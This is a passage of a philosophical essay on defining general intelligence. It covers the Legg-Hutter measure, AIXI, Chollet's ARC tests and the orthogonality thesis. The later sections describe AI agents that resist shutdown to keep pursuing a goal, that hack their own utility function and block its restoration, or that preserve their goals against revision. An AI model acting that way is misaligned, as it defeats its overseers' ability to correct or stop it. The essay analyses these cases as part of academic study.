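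The order reverses in the second row even though both agents behave the same as before. The specialist is ahead by 0.2 in the first environment and behind by 0.6 in each of the others, so it wins whenever the other two together have less than a third of the first one's weight. Those weights depend on the language used to measure complexity. For example, chess is a very simple environment in a programming language with a built-in command for it.

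Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because chess has no short description in an ordinary programming language. If the shortest description took 1,000 bits, even perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score. They rank Deep Blue below a program that only records which actions have led to reward after which observations, and usually repeats the best one. A program that also remembers the previous cycle ranks higher, because it can learn patterns such as alternating between two actions. A program that looks two cycles ahead ranks higher again. For example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward now, or climb for no reward and then slide down in the next cycle for a reward eight times as large, and only an agent that looks ahead will choose to climb as a means to sliding.

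This ordering seems sensible, but it is less clear where humans belong in it. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. That would be an odd result for a measure derived from definitions of human intelligence.

### Reward and the agent's own ends

The formula also differs from instrumental rationality by giving every agent the same end. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that it is as hard to get a very low score as a very high one. An agent that always chose the action leading to the least reward would need to predict and plan as well as the best reward-maximiser. It would be just as skilled at choosing means to its end, yet it would get the lowest possible score. The formula therefore measures instrumental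 rationality only in agents whose goal is reward, while Bostrom's definition also covers agents with other goals.

One remedy is to give the agent an end of its own. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference to utility. Without some such condition, there may be no best policy. This brings the theory closer to the traveller of the first section, who valued catching her flight whether or not anyone rewarded her for it. However, it makes agents harder to compare, because two agents with different utility functions no longer share a scale.

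### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. It combines prediction with planning.

To predict, it treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, with an initial probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results. This is Bayesian updating, and with these initial probabilities it is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff.

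To plan, AIXI works out what each action would lead to under every remaining hypothesis, assuming that it will also choose well later. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which extends the theory to quantum information, gives a formula that alternates between maximizing over the agent's next action and averaging over what it might observe. AIXI plans this way for every possible history, as the traveller did on a small scale when she chose one action in case the station board showed that the train was late and another in case it didn't.

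A small example shows how the two parts work together. Suppose an agent can pull a left or a right lever, and only two environments fit what it has seen. In both, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The right lever always gives 0 in the simpler environment, which has probability 2/3, and 1 in the other, which has probability 1/3. (Dividing all the rewards by ten would keep the total from exceeding 1 without affecting the comparison.) If the agent has only one pull, it should choose the left lever, because the right one has an expected reward of only 0.33. If it has ten pulls, always choosing left earns 6. Trying right first earns 10 if the right lever gives 1 and 5.4 if it gives 0, which averages 6.93. Trying the right lever first has the higher expected total whenever more than three pulls remain. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it values information for the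 reward it will help earn.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when each environment has the weight that AIXI initially gives it, though AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment. Its optimality is close to being true by definition, since AIXI maximises the same weighted sum that the formula uses to score it.

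The report also relates AIXI to current systems. Training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation to universal prediction that improves with scale. The theory suggests adding explicit planning to such a predictor to get a general agent. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far today's agents already do this. They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained model, because AIXI is a method of learning. It is fairer to compare AIXI with a model's design and training procedure, or to compare the trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

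### A score nobody can compute

No program can calculate K(μ) for every environment. Someone may find a short program that describes an environment, but to show it is the shortest, they would have to know what every shorter program eventually prints, and some of those run forever. Since the weights depend on K, nobody can compute the score or build AIXI exactly.

Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Researchers could still estimate universal intelligence by running an agent in a sample of environments, using a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's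 C-Test already does something similar for sequences of letters. In one of its easier questions, the test taker has to continue the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m). But the C-Test measures only prediction, since the test taker never acts on an environment.

This reply is enough to defend the definition, but it gives little basis for ranking real systems. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually hard to prove which of two complex agents scores higher. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues report that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. They use the score only as an informal guide to what "more intelligent" means.

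### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This does little harm to pure prediction, because it adds at most a fixed number of errors. But a shift of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, which can easily reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter recognised this, but expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

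Leike and Hutter showed that the problem is more serious for an agent that has to act. Suppose that in the lever example the agent's language gives probability 0.9 to a third environment, in which the left lever gives a reward of 0.6 as before, but a single pull of the right lever permanently ends all reward. The two original environments share the remaining 0.1 in the same proportions. With ten pulls left, trying the right lever now has an expected total reward of about 0.69, compared with 6 for staying with the left. The agent therefore always pulls left. The left lever gives the same reward in all three environments, so the agent never gets evidence against the third and never finds out whether the right lever gives a reward.

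Leike and Hutter call such an assignment of probabilities a dogmatic prior. They proved that for any computable policy, some reference machine makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's prospects are not extremely poor. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with another. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

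Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural ones by how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that need a short translation to and from a standard one. That leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it may not exclude the dogmatic ones. For example, if AIXI is to abandon a policy only when its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum, programs written for the ordinary machine need only about ten extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translation in the other direction is also fairly short when the policy is simple.

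Extra exploration is a better remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) confirms that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if it has a bad prior, and recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts as if it were true. But exploring is risky if some mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that explores enough to do well on average in the long run, but only by taking actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

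### Why some environments must count for more

Giving all environments equal weight would avoid the choice of language, but then no method would be better than any other. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, which go back to work by David Wolpert and William Macready.

Suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Whatever the first two digits are, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1, so every rule for guessing is right in four of the eight possible sequences. If all eight have equal weight, guessing that the third digit will match the second is no better than guessing that it will differ. Now suppose that 000 and 111 count double because they are simpler to describe. Guessing a match is then right for 6 of the 10 units of weight, and guessing a difference is right for 4.

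Bruce Edmonds argues that no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that those theorems weight all environments equally, while their measure gives simpler environments more weight. This answers Edmonds, but it makes the case for their measure depend on whether simpler environments deserve that extra weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

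There is good reason to favour environments with some regularity, because without it experience would be useless and intelligence would make no difference. This does not justify the specific weights 2^(−K(μ)), let alone a particular language for measuring K. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could instead count only tasks of present or future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. Excluding all other tasks would remove many of AIXI's guarantees, but it would make the measure more relevant to the systems people want to build. Either way, general intelligence means doing well across a chosen range of environments, and which of two agents is more general may depend on that choice.

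### Optimisation power and resources

The Legg-Hutter score also doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. Yudkowsky's definition requires efficiency, but he begins with a separate measure of what an agent achieves, called optimisation power. To calculate it, one ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it brought about. The optimisation power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that share. An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes has exerted 10 bits, and one that achieves the fourth best has exerted 8.

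Since this measure needs only a ranking, it can compare agents that want different things, and an agent that seeks the least reward can score as highly as one that seeks the most. Average utility would not work because, as Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* explains, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five doesn't change its preferences.

In a discussion of *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from the power to change the world. A man who loses his limbs has less of this power but is no less intelligent. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as how efficiently an agent uses its time, computing resources, senses and limbs. If efficiency didn't count, a commenter in the same discussion pointed out, the best method would usually be to try every possibility. Yudkowsky also wants a measure that does not rate natural selection as intelligent as human engineers,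 who could design far better products than it has if they had its billions of years.

Legg objected in that discussion that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a vast space is easy to find if every point slopes towards it. Another commenter, Toby, compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same, so only two sequences qualify and producing one takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. Far more sequences qualify, so this takes fewer bits, but it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it, and that it would be harder for someone who could only try answers at random. This is true, but it means that optimisation power measures how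 rare a result is, and someone judging intelligence also needs to know how hard the result was to find.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to dividing by resources. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second may be much better designed. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for comparing minds that use the same resources. That would rank some minds by intelligence, but it wouldn't measure how far apart they are, and it would leave some pairs unranked.

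Legg and Hutter reject efficiency as part of the definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. Pei Wang takes the opposite view. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes his definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition AIXI, which has unlimited computation, would hardly count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter have the better case when the question is what a system can bring about, which is why Bostrom cared about intelligence. Efficiency matters more for judging how well designed a system is, or what it could do with more resources.

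### Results without search

AIXI chooses actions by predicting and comparing their outcomes, but an agent can score well without doing so. The formula depends only on which actions an agent takes after each history, so any process that produces the same actions gets the same score.

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass for human in conversation by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Leike and Hutter proved that an agent using a table can also score as close to AIXI as one likes. The table stores AIXI's actions for a large enough number of cycles, after which the agent repeats any fixed action forever, because the remaining rewards count for so little. Such an agent forecasts nothing when it acts. Legg and Hutter do not mind whether a machine that can solve a huge range of problems uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Others disagree, including Ricardo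 Gudwin, who thinks that testing a system's intelligence requires examining how it works inside.

Nobody could build such a table for more than a short run. With ten possible observations per cycle, a hundred cycles would require about 10^100 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system with a high score must therefore use a more compact method, and searching over outcomes is an obvious candidate. But a high score alone does not show that a system forecasts outcomes and chooses among them. That inference also depends on the limits of physical machines and on what other compact methods can do, neither of which is part of the definition of intelligence.

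## Intelligence as efficient learning, distinct from success

A table that stored a perfect agent's actions could score almost as highly as the agent on Legg and Hutter's measure, because the measure counts only results. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that results are the wrong thing to count. He says developers who know a task in advance can give a system as much skill at it as they like, by building in knowledge or supplying enough examples. He imagines a program that stores past situations with a good action for each, and responds to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, the program could master any video game, but it could hardly cope with situations unlike those it had stored.

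OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had some of this weakness. It beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, within days players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because they had to learn the game, and the ability they used to learn it would help them with other tasks. We can't infer the same about Deep Blue, because its engineers did most of the learning.

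Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Yudkowsky divided results by time and computing power, but Chollet divides by what the system already knew and how much practice it had. In simplified form, a task on which the system reaches the required skill contributes

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

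and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks in the scope, with more weight on those that people value more. Priors are the share of a solution's information that the system has from the start, and experience is the relevant information it takes in during practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the system's initial knowledge nor the simplest program that handles the practice examples would supply.

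Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. If the first needs experience of 0.3, it scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. If the second needs 0.8, it scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. A system whose developers built in nine tenths of the solution has priors of 0.9 and at most 0.1 left to generalise, so it can't score above about 0.11, however well it performs. These quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so, like the Legg-Hutter score, they can't be computed exactly.

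Chollet rejects a single scale of intelligence for all possible minds, because human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the only one. Two surgeons may be equally good at diagnosing rare conditions even if one took twice as long to learn. The faster learner has an advantage when a new disease appears, but until then the two are equally good at choosing means to a patient's recovery. Chollet's measure therefore differs from instrumental rationality in assessing how efficiently an agent learned to choose well, rather than how well it chooses.

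### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to make skill hard to buy. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns one grid into the other, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. Here is a simple puzzle of this kind:

| | Grid before | Grid after |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | green bar of 5 cells above a red bar of 2 | green bar |
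| Example 2 | red bar of 6 cells above a green bar of 3 | red bar |
| Example 3 | green bar of 2 cells above a red bar of 4 | red bar |
| Test | blue bar of 4 cells above a yellow bar of 7 and a grey bar of 3 | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep whatever is green, to keep the top bar or to keep the longest. The second example rules out green and the third rules out the top bar. That leaves the longest, so the answer is the yellow bar, although yellow never appeared in the examples. Solving the puzzle only requires seeing touching cells as one object and comparing lengths. Chollet wanted ARC to rely only on such basic knowledge, which he thinks people have from birth.

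A developer who knew the rule could program it in a line or two, and one who knew the test would consist of bar puzzles could train a model on a million of them. Neither the program nor the model would be able to solve a puzzle about completing a symmetrical pattern. ARC therefore varies the rule from puzzle to puzzle, and its organisers keep some puzzles secret.

People find the puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on secret puzzles from the original test, ARC-AGI-1, and at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in its successor, ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware. Without those limits, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2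 by 17 November 2026, according to the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to find out how each game works, and what counts as winning, by playing it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% respectively.

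The number of moves matters under Chollet's definition because each move gives the player experience of the game. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

Frieder (2026) shows in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* how a system can learn a game without training on it. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a short run of moves, then writes down which rules it has confirmed and which guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

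In 2019 Chollet thought, based on the evidence, that deep-learning models were close to his program that copies the nearest match. The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that this is no longer true. But they don't settle whether the models learn as efficiently as people under his full definition, which also accounts for what a system already knows. Large models are trained on far more text than anyone could read before being tested, and Chollet's guidelines exclude systems with more built-in knowledge than people have.

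Models trained from scratch do much worse. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model on ARC puzzles alone, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a larger model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. But both models are tiny by current standards, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from knowledge and how much from size.

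### Intelligence and power

Success can also come from a person's position. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person ever by that standard. He doesn't deny that such people are clever, but thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee success, as Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty.

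A defender of the goal-achievement definition can reply that a fair comparison holds resources and starting position fixed. Legg and Hutter's formula does this, because it evaluates every agent in the same environments, and a political office is part of the environment. Comparing Stalin with Trevithick would require asking how each would have done in the other's place. The formula also averages over many environments, whereas Stalin's career shows his success in only one. Even that success is weak evidence of ability, since if a thousand equally able people compete for one office, one of them will still get it.

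I think these replies succeed, but they make the definition less useful for predicting who will get their way.

Knowing that requires asking about resources as well as intelligence. Patel draws a similar conclusion about AI. He argues that systems don't gain much power just by getting better at jobs such as coding, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink them. A reader commented on Patel's essay that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could cooperate in ways people cannot, and that one system might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. This is a serious reason to expect intelligent AI to become powerful, but it depends partly on the number of copies, which is a resource.

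Motivation causes a different problem. Suppose a teacher gives a child matrix puzzles, which involve choosing the piece that completes a pattern. The child doesn't want to solve them but gets them right anyway. Her answers are a sign of intelligence, even though solving the puzzles wasn't her goal. Ticking boxes at random would have been quicker, so a goal of getting the lesson over with wouldn't explain her correct answers.

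It is more natural to treat intelligence as an ability, meaning what someone could achieve if they had the goal. This also covers a child who could solve a set of puzzles but refuses to. The Legg-Hutter formula scores what an agent does, so it would give this child a low score. Chollet assumes the system is trying to become skilled and doesn't model why it would. But a tester can't observe an ability directly, and a low score may only mean that the test-taker wasn't trying.

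### Testing abilities one by one

Psychologists can use psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, to assess intelligence without asking how well people achieve their own goals. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory places broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing beneath *g*.

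In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues apply this theory to machines. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities, weighted equally: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

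Chollet had already objected to using such lists as a strict template for AI. Psychologists still disagree about which abilities belong on them, and some entries, such as reading and writing, are learned and hard to tell apart from skills. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so a battery of sports tests would reveal a general factor, but that factor would reflect how human bodies work and would not show that those bodies are suited to every environment.

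Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine, so a machine's total score can be misleading. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth gets 90%, the same as one that scores 90% on each. If the missing ability is storing memories, the first system can't remember what it learned the day before.

An average score can hide unevenness even within simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged only 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong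 answers.

A single-try score of 97% could come from a model that always fails the same 3% of questions, or from one that has a 3% chance of failing any question. If each question is asked four times, the first model answers 97% of them correctly all four times, and the second about 89% (0.97⁴). Someone relying on the model would want to know which kind it is. The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

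### One system under each definition

GPT-6.2 Astra has taken all of these tests except the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Its success in unfamiliar games and on many other tasks suggests that it would have a higher Legg-Hutter score than earlier models. Under the Legg-Hutter definition, the model with preserved reasoning would also be a different and more capable agent than the model without it, since the two act differently.

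By Chollet's definition, the model's results in new games count strongly in favour of its being intelligent, but its intelligence remains uncertain until someone accounts for what it learned in training. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It declined to call the earlier GPT-6 Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

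A psychometric assessment would give a profile of a model's abilities. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the most consistent model on that exam, at 92.4%. It therefore still fails some groups of questions that most people would find easy. If intelligence were power, the model would hardly count as intelligent, since it holds no office and owns nothing.

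Experiments can't refute these definitions, but they can test the claims that come with them. Chollet's claim that skill at one task is poor evidence of general ability got some support from GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored very low on ARC-AGI-3. However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The model therefore scored low partly because it kept losing track of what it had worked out, which would count as a weakness of memory in a psychometric profile.

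A more decisive test would measure many systems in all of these ways and then give them jobs their developers had not foreseen. If efficient learners did better than systems that had needed far more data to acquire equally broad skills, that would favour Chollet's measure. If broad skill predicted success equally well regardless of how a system had acquired it, his correction for prior knowledge would add little for anyone who only wants to know what the system can do. The results would support using ability profiles if the profiles predicted which jobs a system would fail at and its average score did not.

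## Whether general intelligence includes judging one's ends

None of the definitions in the last two sections requires an intelligent system to judge whether its goals are worth pursuing. People can do this, as when someone who has spent years trying to get rich decides that money isn't worth the effort and takes up something else. If any general intelligence would do the same, a very capable machine with a terrible goal might abandon it.

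### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point stands for a possible agent. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a system that can rewrite itself and has the urgent goal of being stupid won't stay intelligent for long. But he thinks a highly intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

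Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or that programmers could easily give a machine the goal they chose. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but argues that competition would favour agents whose goals lead them to improve their own intelligence and keep their options open. Paperclip maximisers would then be rare, but that wouldn't refute the thesis.

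Bostrom uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, which shows how someone can have an odd preference and still plan excellently. The man does care about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday comes. Suppose he needs a tooth out. On Monday he would rather have it out on Tuesday in agony than on Wednesday with a slight ache. But he knows that on Tuesday morning he will want to postpone it, so if he plans well, he will protect his Monday preference by asking a friend to drag him to the dentist.

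The example doesn't show that general intelligence consists only of skill in choosing means, and critics of the thesis deny that it does.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the thesis as part of an argument that AI threatens humanity's survival. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it.
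2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. This is general intelligence, and since people can reflect on their goals, a general intelligence presumably can too. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

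One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then apply only to the instrumental part, and the rest of the machine's intelligence might still lead it to change its goals. The argument works only if both premises use the same notion of intelligence.

Suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any person, threatens nobody because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a system would have to notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it would play better with more computing power. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to follow an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine able to widen its view like the general could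 widen it further and ask whether winning at Go matters. Stopping short of that question seems arbitrary to them.

But there is a reason for a machine to stop at means and not go on to judge its ends. A general who gives up a battle to help win the war can do so without asking whether the war is just. Similarly, a machine looking for ways to win at Go will consider its power supply because losing power would stop it from winning. It need not consider whether winning matters, because the answer makes no difference to who wins. A machine could therefore become dangerous just by searching widely for means.

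Müller and Cannon also argue that a machine with every human ability would be able to judge its goals and might well change them.

### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a general intelligence might go on pursuing a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but not do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a general intelligence can change its goals, but not that every one would.

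Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, because by definition it has all the relevant abilities that people have. He also rules out its revising its goals without acting on the new ones, because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. If a machine announced that it now wanted to protect forests but went on making paperclips, its goal would still be to make paperclips.

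Häggström expects a superintelligence to think a great deal about its instrumental goals, because choosing these well is part of pursuing any final goal. He is less sure that it would choose to reflect on its final goals. People seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but he thinks this could depend on how people design the machine. His answer to Müller and Cannon therefore relies mainly on the possibility that the machine would reflect on its final goal and keep it.

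### Judging a new goal by the present one

Suppose something prompts a paperclip-making machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and since it hasn't yet changed its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Dung makes the same point in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* with a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other team, so the change would be bad by the standard of his present goal.

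*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument and shows that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose a machine will make 100 paperclips tomorrow if it keeps its goal of making paperclips. If it changes its goal tonight to counting grains of sand, it will make no paperclips and count 10,000 grains. The table shows how three different agents value each choice.

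| How the agent evaluates tomorrow | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| It foresees what it will do and counts paperclips | 100 | 0 |
| It wrongly assumes it will make paperclips either way, and counts them | 100 | 100 |
| It foresees what it will do and counts whatever it will want by then | 100 | 10,000 |

An agent whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to keep that goal only if it foresees how changing it would affect its behavior and judges the result by the number of paperclips. An agent that doesn't foresee the effect is indifferent to the change and might make it. An agent that judges future outcomes by whatever goal it will have then will look for a goal that is easy to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. After that, it only has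 to stop anyone from changing the function back.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function, no optimal policy will change the agent in ways that serve its original goal less well. The agent may still rewrite itself for other reasons, such as to compute faster. Its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification.

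The theorem supports Häggström's answer for agents of this kind, but it doesn't show that every general intelligence is such an agent. Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and itself may well change its final goal, and that the usual argument against this makes questionable assumptions about what goals are. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, states that argument only for an entity that is "purely fixated" on maximising its utility function and can predict which actions would alter that function.

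People don't fit this description well. Bostrom mentions that someone who doesn't much like children now may still decide to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they are unclear about what their goals are, and that a superintelligence would be less confused. But a machine might also come out of training with vague or conflicting goals, and we couldn't use the theorem to predict how it would resolve the conflict.

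The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it switched for that reason, its final goal had all along been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Häggström admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine could have paperclips as a stable final goal, which is what his critics doubt.

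### When a paperclip maximiser changes its mind

Häggström also describes a case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to far more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal.

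Once it has done so, it no longer cares about the heap, so it must be confident beforehand that its captor will keep the bargain. The example also depends on the machine's decision theory. Häggström notes that it seems not to work for functional decision theory, a newer and controversial approach developed partly to protect agents from this sort of blackmail.

Bostrom gives a less violent example. If others can inspect an agent's goals, the agent might make keeping promises a final goal so that they will trust it. In both cases, the agent adopts the new goal because doing so serves the old one. Müller and Cannon have in mind an agent that concludes its old goal wasn't worth pursuing, which neither of these agents does. Bostrom also allows that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. This comes closer to what Müller and Cannon describe, but the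 agent must already want to change.

An agent might also be free to give up a goal for no reason at all. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button that day. If she doesn't press it, she paints while she has the goal and stops when she no longer has it, leaving the wall unfinished. One critic, in an online discussion of the paper, replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one.

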